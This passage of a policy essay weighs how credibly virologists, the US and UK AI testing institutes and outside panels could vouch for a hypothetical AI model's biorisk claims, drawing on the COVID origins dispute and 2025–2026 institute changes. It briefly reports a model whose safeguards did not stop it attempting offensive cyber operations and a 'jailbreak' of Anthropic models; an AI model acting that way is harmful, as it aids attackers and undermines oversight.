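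Fauci told the Senate in May 2021 that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute, relying on the narrow definition of the term. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, used something close to the broad definition and accused him of lying. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense but not the regulated one. The government suspended EcoHealth's funding that month and in January 2025 barred the group and Daszak from federal money for five years.

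Few people could have followed this. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,060 likely voters, found that 55% were not very familiar or not at all familiar with gain-of-function research. The pollster then gave respondents a definition close to Paul's and asked whether Fauci had told the truth about government funding for it; 36% said yes and 43% said no. The result might have been different if the pollster had used the regulatory definition.

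The term "uplift" could cause the same trouble. Suppose an official testified that Larkfield's model gave "no meaningful uplift", meaning that any uplift stayed below a regulatory threshold. The official could be accurate and still look like a liar once someone published a transcript in which the model had plainly helped.

### What the evidence supports

FactCheck.org's *Paul Distorts Fauci’s Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (2026) summarises the case for spillover, which rests mainly on evidence from the market. The earliest known cases cluster around the market, including those with no known link to it. Investigators found traces of the virus where traders had sold susceptible live mammals, and some samples also contained those animals' DNA. Genetic analyses also suggest that the virus jumped into people twice, both times in connection with the market, which would be a strange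 coincidence if it had come from a laboratory.

However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Chinese doctors looked for early cases partly by asking about links to the market, so they may have missed cases without such links. A busy market could also have spread a virus that arrived with an infected person.

Supporters of the accident theory first point out that the virus's closest known relatives live in bats in southern China and Laos, hundreds of miles from Wuhan, but that Wuhan had one of the world's main centres for studying such viruses. In 2018 EcoHealth, Baric and the Wuhan institute asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund a project that included inserting cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency refused, and no one has shown that the work was done. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers chemist and longtime critic of risky virus research, argued for a laboratory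 origin before the Senate in *Written Testimony of Richard H. Ebright* (2024).

The main weakness of this case is that no evidence shows the Wuhan institute had a virus close enough to the pandemic one to have started the outbreak. FactCheck.org also notes that the virus's supposedly suspicious features occur in nature, and that reports of sick laboratory workers are too vague to settle anything.

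China holds much of the evidence that could settle where the virus came from. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. But China had not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals at the markets, or information about work and safety at Wuhan's laboratories. The group said it could therefore neither investigate a laboratory accident properly nor rule one out. The report was not unanimous, as one member resigned shortly before publication and three asked the group to remove their names.

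The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 2024. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. About one in five put the chance of an origin other than natural spillover at 50% or more. As a group, specialists favour spillover, but with far less certainty than "Proximal Origin" expressed.

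### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies looked at much the same evidence, along with secret reporting, and disagreed with each other. The table combines their declassified 2023 assessment with the CIA's change of position in 2025.

| More likely origin | Who holds this view | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | FBI | Moderate |
| | Department of Energy | Low |
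| | CIA, since January 2025 | Low |
| Natural spillover | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Low |
| Undecided | One unnamed agency | None given |

All the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. The agencies that favoured a laboratory origin did not agree on which laboratory. Low confidence means that analysts considered their information fragmentary or its sources doubtful, so a low-confidence judgement that an accident is "more likely" may be little better than a guess.

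The CIA was undecided until 25 January 2025, when it released an assessment favouring a laboratory origin. Analysts had prepared the assessment under the Biden administration, and it did not depend on new intelligence. But John Ratcliffe, who had argued for the laboratory theory for years, released it two days after becoming director, so a Democrat could easily dismiss it as politics. The agency had labelled the assessment low confidence and still considered both explanations plausible, which conveyed its uncertainty much better than the Iraq estimate's white paper had.

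The White House was less careful. In April 2025 it replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with *Lab Leak* (2025), a page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". The page makes five claims, including that the virus has a feature "not found in nature" and that evidence of a natural origin would already have surfaced if it existed, and gives no confidence level for any of them. It also treats all human cases as coming from a single introduction, although published analyses point to two.

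### New documents in 2026

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released declassified records that included a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory's analysts concluded that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research activities needed for a laboratory origin. That finding is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that an accident happened. Gabbard's office published the records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which expresses more certainty than any agency's assessment.

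Gabbard also accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that these accusations went beyond what the documents appear to show. That assessment carries some weight because the group has spent years pressing for evidence of a laboratory origin and might have been expected to welcome the accusations.

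Paul published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary in July and argued that they showed Fauci telling the public one thing while believing another. He relied heavily on an entry from 26 January 2020 in which Fauci wrote that the market "was not the source, it was the amplifier". Fauci wrote in the next sentence that "somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans". Tuquero (2026) found in *Did Fauci’s private diary entries contradict his public stances on lab leak* that Fauci's private views largely matched his public ones.

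That answers the charge of simple lying, but Fauci could still have told the public more. On 17 February 2020 he told *USA Today* that he could not exclude an accidental or deliberate release but thought it "extremely unlikely". He did not say that scientists he had consulted 16 days earlier had been deeply divided, or why some had since changed their minds.

At a Senate hearing on 29 July, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination 111 times, and the committee voted on 6 August to hold him in contempt, according to Senator Rand Paul's office (2026). Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026) reports that Fauci's lawyers had accused Paul of a "years-long public crusade". Questioning under oath can give listeners a reason to believe someone they don't know, but this hearing gave them nothing to assess. Fauci had a legal right to stay silent, but people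 who already suspected him could take his silence as an admission.

### What Americans believe

More than half of Americans thought the virus came from a Chinese laboratory even in spring 2020, when most prominent scientists were calling the idea implausible. The table shows the share who considered a laboratory origin definitely or probably true, using YouGov figures up to 2023 and a May 2025 poll of 1,660 adults reported by Mahoning Matters.

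| Date | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 54% | not given | not given |
| May–June 2021 | 59% | not given | not given |
| March 2023 | 66% | 53% | 85% |
| May 2025 | 57% | 40% | 81% |

Belief in the lab-leak theory fell by nine points after 2023, even though the CIA and the White House had both endorsed it since then. Most of the fall was among Democrats, and the partisan gap grew from 32 points to 41. Democrats may have begun to see the theory as Trump's, much as some became less willing to get a vaccine after he endorsed it. The polls cannot confirm this, because pollsters did not survey the same people each time or ask why they had changed their minds.

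These percentages probably overstate how convinced the public is. In another survey in May 2020, respondents divided 100 points among possible causes of the pandemic. Those who had not just read about its origins gave a laboratory accident an average of 21 points, the same as the specialists' later average. The respondents were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, which explains part of the difference from YouGov's 54%. But people may also agree that something is "probably true" without thinking much about the alternatives.

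Suspicion of officials is more bipartisan than belief in a laboratory origin. Rasmussen Reports found in May 2026 that 63% of likely voters, including 78% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, thought American officials had probably helped cover up China's role in the pandemic. Evidently some Democrats suspect a cover-up without believing that the virus came from a laboratory.

### Did the dispute itself reduce trust?

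Polls alone cannot show how much damage the origins dispute did, because Americans were arguing about masks, school closures and vaccines at the same time. An experiment with the respondents who divided 100 points comes closer. In *Narratives and opinion polarization*, Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 3,086 Americans to read that the virus came from a laboratory accident, to read that it came from wildlife, or to read nothing. The texts came from Fox News and CNN, with the outlets' names removed.

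Readers of the accident story raised their estimate of the chance of an accident from 21% to 33%, but their measured trust in science did not change. The wildlife story slightly increased trust, raising the share who completely agreed with a favourable statement about science by about three percentage points.

This result is only partly reassuring. The statement that science is improving lives and should progress rapidly "despite potential ethical and safety concerns" measures enthusiasm for research more than belief in what scientists say. The story also blamed a Chinese laboratory, and in May 2020 readers did not yet know about the authors' private messages or Daszak's undeclared interests. To measure the damage from those, researchers would have to tell people about them and then ask whether they believed an American virologist on another subject.

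An accident story can still reduce support for scientists. *Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (Bolsen and Palm, 2020) described an experiment in which 1,071 Americans read about a natural origin, a laboratory conspiracy, both or neither. The published version, *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, reported that people who believed more strongly in an unnatural origin were less willing to fund research on animal coronaviruses. However, the conspiracy story mixed accidental leaks with deliberate ones, which made it more sinister than the account most supporters of the accident theory give.

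*Outsciencing the scientists* found a stronger association in surveys from seven European countries. People who thought someone had released the virus deliberately had 57% lower odds of trusting scientists than people who did not. If 80% of other people trusted scientists, about 63% of this group would. But people who already distrusted scientists may have been more likely to believe in a deliberate release.

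Trends in confidence in NIH also suggest that the dispute had a limited effect, at least recently. In September 2024, more than a year after Congress released the authors' messages, 74% of Americans were confident in NIH as a source of public health information. A year later the share was 62%, mainly because Democrats had lost confidence, according to The Washington Times (2025). In August 2026, after the diary, the hearing and the contempt vote, it was 61%, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found. The summer's accusations against NIH's most famous former official made no visible difference to the total, while a change of leadership had lowered it by 12 points. However, much of the dispute's effect on Republicans' confidence had probably occurred by 2024, and opposite changes in the two parties could have cancelled out.

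### Doubted in both directions

Ben thought Calder leaned toward alarm and the Trade Office toward reassurance, so he could learn something when either said the opposite. Virologists may face a worse problem, because a suspicious listener can find a motive for anything they say about biological risk.

The motive for reassurance is easier to see. If the public decided that the pandemic had started in a laboratory, virologists could lose funding and freedom to do their work. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, argues that the theory has fed an anti-science movement that endangers research and pandemic preparation. That may well be true, but a sceptic would expect virologists to say so even if it weren't.

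Warnings can look self-serving too. Fear of biological attacks has brought NIH a lot of money since the anthrax letters of 2001, and *Featured Files* (2026), published by Senator Rand Paul's office, draws attention to Fauci's part in building the federal biodefence programme. Someone who blames virologists for the pandemic might also see a warning about AI as an attempt to shift the blame.

Suppose Ben thinks virologists would warn about Larkfield's model 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 50% of the time if it were not. If he starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, a warning would raise his estimate to only 23% and a reassurance would lower it to 17%, so he would learn almost nothing from either. Most Americans are less suspicious than Ben, since about three-quarters have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. But none of these polls measured confidence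 in virologists separately.

Partisan trust in NIH has also reversed. Jay Bhattacharya, who became its director in April 2025, opposed lockdowns during the pandemic, and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, privately dismissed him and his co-authors as "fringe". Bhattacharya also favours the laboratory explanation. By spring 2026, Republicans in the Harvard poll trusted NIH's health recommendations far more than Democrats did. But in September 2025 Annenberg still found Democrats more confident in NIH than Republicans, so the size and timing of the reversal are uncertain, as they are for the CDC.

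Many people trust NIH's career scientists more than its leaders. In February 2026, 67% of Americans were confident in career scientists at NIH, the CDC and the FDA, and 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders, according to CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA*. NIH would probably convince more people about Larkfield's transcripts if its career virologists signed the attestation and its director was not involved.

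The reversal also makes an unusual pairing possible, because NIH's leadership and many academic virologists are now on opposite sides of the origins dispute. If both examined Larkfield's transcripts separately and reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to shared loyalty.

### What failed as attestation

Daszak could have disclosed his interests in one sentence. Readers could then have decided how much to discount the *Lancet* statement, and his critics would have had much less to uncover. The intelligence agencies handled a similar problem better. According to The Washington Times (2026), officials considered Fauci as an outside reviewer of their origins assessment but rejected him because people would see a conflict of interest.

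Disclosure would not have solved everything, because the question was partly whether virology research had caused the pandemic. Most of the people best able to interpret a coronavirus genome worked with such viruses, often with NIH funding, and some had colleagues in Wuhan. Excluding all of them would have left too little expertise, but epidemiologists, biosafety specialists and statisticians could have shared the judgement, along with virologists who had publicly taken the other side.

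The record of Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, suggests how that might work. In May 2021, he and 17 other scientists, including Baric, called in *Science* for a serious investigation of both explanations. He then led one of the main studies that placed the start of the outbreak at the market. Because he had taken the accident theory seriously when many colleagues would not, his conclusion should persuade a sceptic more than the same conclusion from Daszak. Some other supporters of a natural origin were less careful about how they sounded and declared the case closed in 2022. Vincent Munster, a virus ecologist who also leans towards a natural origin, complained that colleagues defended their theories "like a religion" (Pulitzer Center).

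"Proximal Origin" could have avoided the most damaging comparison with its authors' private messages by disclosing their doubts. It could have said that several of them had suspected an accident in early February, listed the findings that changed their minds and described what still puzzled them. Newspapers would have reported the suspicion more prominently than the conclusion, but the doubts came out anyway three years later, in a form chosen by the authors' opponents. An attester that starts out divided over Larkfield's transcripts should expect its internal messages to become public too, and write its attestation so that they would contain no surprises.

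Larkfield's own biologists are in much the same position as the virologists of 2020, because they would be judging whether their employer's product is dangerous. Outside virologists have less at stake, but if AI models make it easier to work with viruses, governments may restrict the genetic data and laboratory protocols that virologists publish and rely on. A finding that the model is harmless would therefore also help protect open research in their field, and the attestation should disclose that interest.

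## What happened to the US and UK AI institutes after 2025

The scientists who test AI models for the British and American governments have less reason than virologists to protect virology research, but they work for politicians who want their countries' AI industries to grow. Both institutes began as an "AI Safety Institute", the British one under a Conservative government and the American one under Joe Biden. New governments then took office in both countries and renamed the institutes. What those governments did is the best evidence so far of how independently either institute could vouch for Larkfield's claim.

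### A new word in the British name

Peter Kyle, then science secretary in the UK's Labour government, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the development of chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study, ahead of cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

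Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and on biology the record supports him. After the renaming, the institute reported how much models helped non-experts write protocols for recreating a virus. The government hopes AI will revive the economy and had no obvious reason to want this finding publicised, so its publication counts in the institute's favour.

The remit did become narrower in one respect. In a written statement, Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech and on what counts as bias, which other parts of his department handled (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also wanted the institute to test models from any country. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. None of this makes the institute a worse judge of AI biorisk claims. Staying out of free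 speech issues may even help it win the trust of Reform UK supporters, who are the most suspicious of officials.

The same announcements described the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Kyle wrote in his letter that the two work closely to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of advanced models, those with both peaceful and military uses. Anyone reading Larkfield's transcripts would need that kind of knowledge. But defence scientists are also used to secrecy, and Britons already suspect scientists of keeping their work to themselves.

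Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear AI systems before they were ready. She also warned that evaluators had to be insulated from partnerships with industry. She was mainly concerned with military uses of AI, but her point about partnerships also applies to biological weapons. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and the press release quoted Anthropic's chief executive.

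A separate Sovereign AI unit negotiated that agreement, so the testers were not doing business with a company they tested. Still, one minister announced both, and a sceptic could reasonably wonder how welcome a damaging finding about Anthropic would be. The institute's work since then is somewhat reassuring. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 comparison of the two institutes, notes that Anthropic's published safety document for its Mythos and Fable models lists multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. So does OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. A tester protecting its partners would probably not have reported several faults to them, although the companies decided what to publish.

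UK AISI is also closer to the centre of government than the word "institute" suggests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. Objections to the White House's influence over the American centre would also apply to these arrangements, unless there is a relevant difference between them.

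### Washington gives its testers a second job

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, less than four months after Kyle renamed the British one. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", so the British and American remits on biology were almost the same.

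The statement also made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and gave it the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Britain's government wanted growth too, and said in its press release that the renamed institute would help drive the uptake of AI. But it didn't ask the institute to argue the industry's case abroad, so CAISI's role is much closer to the imaginary Trade Office's than the British institute's is.

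Lutnick said in his statement that CAISI would lead "unclassified" evaluations of models. The word "unclassified" became important a year later. It meant the results would not be secret by default, although the statement did not require CAISI to publish them.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

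Burns was probably removed because the White House would not accept a director with links to Anthropic, a company it disliked. The removal could be defended on the grounds that he would have been judging the models of his former employer and its competitors, and a rival whose model failed a biological test could easily have complained. But his career was public when officials chose him, and he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic.

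If so, the direction of the bias depends on the company's standing with the White House. Sceptics would doubt a reassurance about Larkfield's model if the White House favoured Larkfield, and doubt a warning if it did not. An all-clear for one of Anthropic's models would be more credible than one for most other companies' models, because it would go against the audience's expectations.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, started well. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explaining why, according to Transformer.

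Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting head. It is unclear whether Fall left by choice. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna first says that Fall resigned and later cites public reporting that the White House had ousted him. Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of political control than Burns's removal.

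### The June order and the pause in publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

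The order does not mention CAISI. It calls for consulting the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, on the design of the process, but does not list either official among those the NSA consults before making its decision. The order also does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at teaching virology.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem.

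A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials described the halt as a pause while the government carried out the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

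Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which gave the public a good reason to want CAISI's opinion. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The letter says the department lifted the controls after 18 days of private negotiation.

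Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but that its work had little influence on the decision. The government told Americans that the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use, but the government scientists who had apparently examined it said nothing publicly. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence justified the order or its reversal.

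### What stopped and what continued

NIST's list of the centre's work includes several items from after the pause, so it is too broad to say that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", as the Associated Press was reporting by November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

| Kind of publication | After June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Continued, with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
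| Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Stopped, according to Khanna |
| Assessments of American models | The list names none, before or after the pause, since the June 2025 renaming |
| General guidance | Continued, with advice on incidents and a draft guide to measuring uplift |

The pause therefore deprived the public mainly of possible future reports on American models, since it had not been receiving such reports regularly. Under Biden the institute announced joint tests with its British counterpart of models that developers had not yet released, but the Congressional Research Service points out that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. In June, shortly after the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI examine models from more companies, it lost permission to disclose its findings.

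The assessments of Chinese models are of little use to anyone interested in claims about AI biorisk. The July assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI carried out with UK AISI, covered the model's ability to hack. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, which is still open for comment, is closer to Larkfield's case. It covers method and gives no verdict on any model, but it could make an unpublished verdict easier to trust. If the centre later announced that Larkfield's model gave no meaningful uplift, outsiders could compare the procedure it described with the one it had recommended and ask about any differences.

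### Security reasons, and the replies from Congress

According to the Journal, the administration's instruction to pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The pause may have been reasonable, since an attacker who reads in a public report that one model is much better than its rivals at a dangerous task learns which one to use. And if the NSA was designing a secret test, it might not have wanted another agency to publish results from a similar one, since developers could tune their models to pass.

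These reasons support withholding details more than they support withholding conclusions. In 2024, UK AISI published colour-coded results, which gave its conclusions without telling attackers which model to choose. CAISI could have published a paragraph on each model, stating which risks it had tested for and whether it had found cause for concern.

The pause was also supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, which set a deadline of 1 August for the classified tests and the voluntary framework. More than three months after that date, the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its reports. The agencies may have missed the deadline. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

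The first congressional objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd agreed with the order's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because its findings helped other researchers and had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models.

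Budd's letter is useful evidence because he had little to gain by politely criticising a president of his own party. It also gives Republicans a reason to want publication even if they trust Trump.

Writing on 3 August, the five Democratic senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but called its process "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They argued that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They asked which agencies judged the risks, what role CAISI played, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. They also wanted Congress to set out the process in law.

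Khanna followed with a narrower complaint in his letter of 13 August. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish what it found. Khanna said that the latest assessments no longer included those findings. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the omission, the changes of director and the missing web page.

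Outside Congress, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's cuts to agencies, its contradictory impulses on regulation and its openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. The Brennan Center is a liberal legal institute that often criticises Trump, so this will persuade few people who did not already agree, and probably fewer than Budd's letter will.

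The three letters are about hacking, China and the reliability of American products, and none mentions biological weapons. In these letters, at least, legislators did not ask CAISI's superiors to let it vouch for claims about AI biorisk.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order did not change existing legal definitions. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

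The order did not single out the centre. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes a similar change at the Pentagon's AI office. Experts were urging that office to share as much with the public as it had before. The centre's new name puts "innovation" ahead of "standards", which the order did not require, but this may only have been done to keep the abbreviation recognisable.

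Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, probably around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

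These accounts differ in detail and both rely on anonymous sources, but they broadly agree. If they are right, the man who helped stop CAISI from publishing in June was supervising some of its senior staff by the autumn.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others saw an advantage, because a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, since closeness to the president might have given CAISI more say over Anthropic's models in June. But an attester also needs people to believe that its findings are its own, and influence inside the government does not help to convince them.

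In Britain, Leung's second job as the prime minister's adviser creates a similar connection, but people know about it and can allow for it. An informal arrangement that the public learns of from former officials is harder to allow for, because nobody outside knows what it covers.

### Money, staff and law

ABC News reports that the American centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so if it employs about 100 people, the American centre has around 30.

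Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the 30 staff have many other duties and would struggle to recruit their own novices and run an eight-week laboratory trial of Larkfield's model, so they would probably have to rely on Larkfield's data.

Neither institute has regulatory powers, and a minister could rename each by announcement, which suggests that they have little legal basis. No statute lists CAISI's responsibilities, and neither the rest of the government nor the AI companies have to act on its findings.

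The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June 2026, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the committee could offer under a ceiling set by House appropriators. The bill would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

The draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override some state laws on AI, and by July Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately.

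Some legislators would prefer to move the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. That would remove one motive to reassure the public, but the president would still control the centre.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff, but it would do less for the centre's reputation. NIH also has duties set in law, and they did not protect public confidence in it when its leadership changed. To make CAISI more believable, Congress would have to protect the things the White House interfered with in 2026, for example by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each test.

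### Which changes suggest bias

A change at an institute is evidence of bias only if it would have been less likely at an unbiased institute. By that standard, the changes in name, remit and freedom to publish differ greatly in how strongly they suggest bias.

| What changed | UK AISI | The American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Name | One word, in February 2025 | Two new names, in June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
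| Remit | Lost bias and free speech, gained criminal misuse | Kept biosecurity, gained duties to industry |
| Freedom to publish | No known restriction since the renaming | A pause on model reviews, though reports on Chinese models continued |

The names are weak evidence about the institutes' impartiality. An impartial American centre would also have become CAISSI, because the president ordered every agency to use his preferred term. But the vocabulary could affect how people hear an attestation. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI", and that Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". A statement about "SI-driven uplift" would remind people in both parties of the president before they learned anything about biology from it, much as the Harvard poll's early questions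 about Trump reminded people of him before they rated the CDC.

The American centre's duties to industry are better evidence of how far to trust it. They give it a reason to reassure the public and no comparable reason to raise the alarm, so people should give its reassurances somewhat less weight. The British institute's narrower remit gives it no such reason to do either.

The pause in publishing is the most serious sign, mainly because it was selective. If reports on dangerous capabilities help attackers, reports on Chinese models should be at least as risky, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and no company can recall it. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, because CAISI needs no one's permission to test a freely available model, whereas American developers share unreleased models in confidence. Favouritism towards American companies alone would also not explain why the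 findings on Chinese propaganda disappeared. But a government should still expect people to notice if it publishes its rivals' weaknesses and not those of its own companies.

Democrats would probably notice first, given their opinion of the administration, but the suspicion could spread to Republicans. Many Republicans already doubt that federal health agencies are independent, and a change of president would give them a new reason to doubt CAISI's independence too.

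### What Ben could learn from silence

Critics fear that the White House might mute or alter the centre's findings, and these would affect a listener differently. Suppose CAISI's tests would indicate danger 80% of the time if Larkfield's model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. Ben again starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of danger. If the centre published everything, a warning would raise his estimate to 50% and a reassurance would lower it to 6%.

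If officials banned every report, Ben would learn nothing from silence and would stay at 20%. If they blocked only warnings, and Ben knew both this and that a test had taken place, he could infer from silence that they had blocked a warning. He should then be as alarmed as if he had heard it, and move to 50%.

Suppressing a warning works much better if Ben doesn't know about the test. If he thought there was only an even chance that CAISI had tested Larkfield's model, silence would move his estimate to just 27%. The removal of the testing agreements from the Commerce Department's website therefore matters more than it looks, because without such information people cannot tell a suppressed warning from a test that never happened.

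Altering findings would do more damage. If Ben thought officials turned half of all warnings into reassurances, even an honest reassurance would lower his estimate only from 20% to 14%, and the centre's scientists could do nothing in the laboratory to change that.

CAISI could protect itself against the first problem without revealing any results by publishing a list of every model it tests, with the date and whether the test covered biology. The second problem is harder to address, because the scientists who ran the test would have to be free to sign the published conclusion or refuse to, and the public would have to be able to see which they did.

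## National academies, JASON and nongovernmental panels as alternatives

The White House removed the head of CAISI four days into the job. It cannot remove professors from an outside committee or fire a charity's staff, which is the main reason to ask outsiders to vouch for Larkfield's claim. But the government can stop funding them, and developers can refuse to show them anything. An outside panel's independence depends on who picks its members, who funds it, who decides which secrets it sees, and who can delay its report.

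### How the National Academies choose and pay for a panel

The National Academy of Sciences dates from 1863, and academies of engineering and medicine followed in 1964 and 1970. Existing members elect new ones, so no president can fill the academies with allies. However, most of their advice comes from committees they assemble for a single study, and committee members often belong to none of the three academies. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had a committee of 12, and the membership list marks only one of them as an academy member. The others included a Microsoft employee, a scientist from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and a virologist at a federal research facility at Fort Detrick.

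The Defense Department sponsored the study and advised on its scope, but the committee and the Academies were solely responsible for the final text. Outside reviewers commented on a confidential draft but were not asked to endorse the result. One was Greg McKelvey of RAND, who co-wrote the RAND paper arguing that AI models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. The Academies evidently did not choose only reviewers likely to agree with the study's calmer conclusions.

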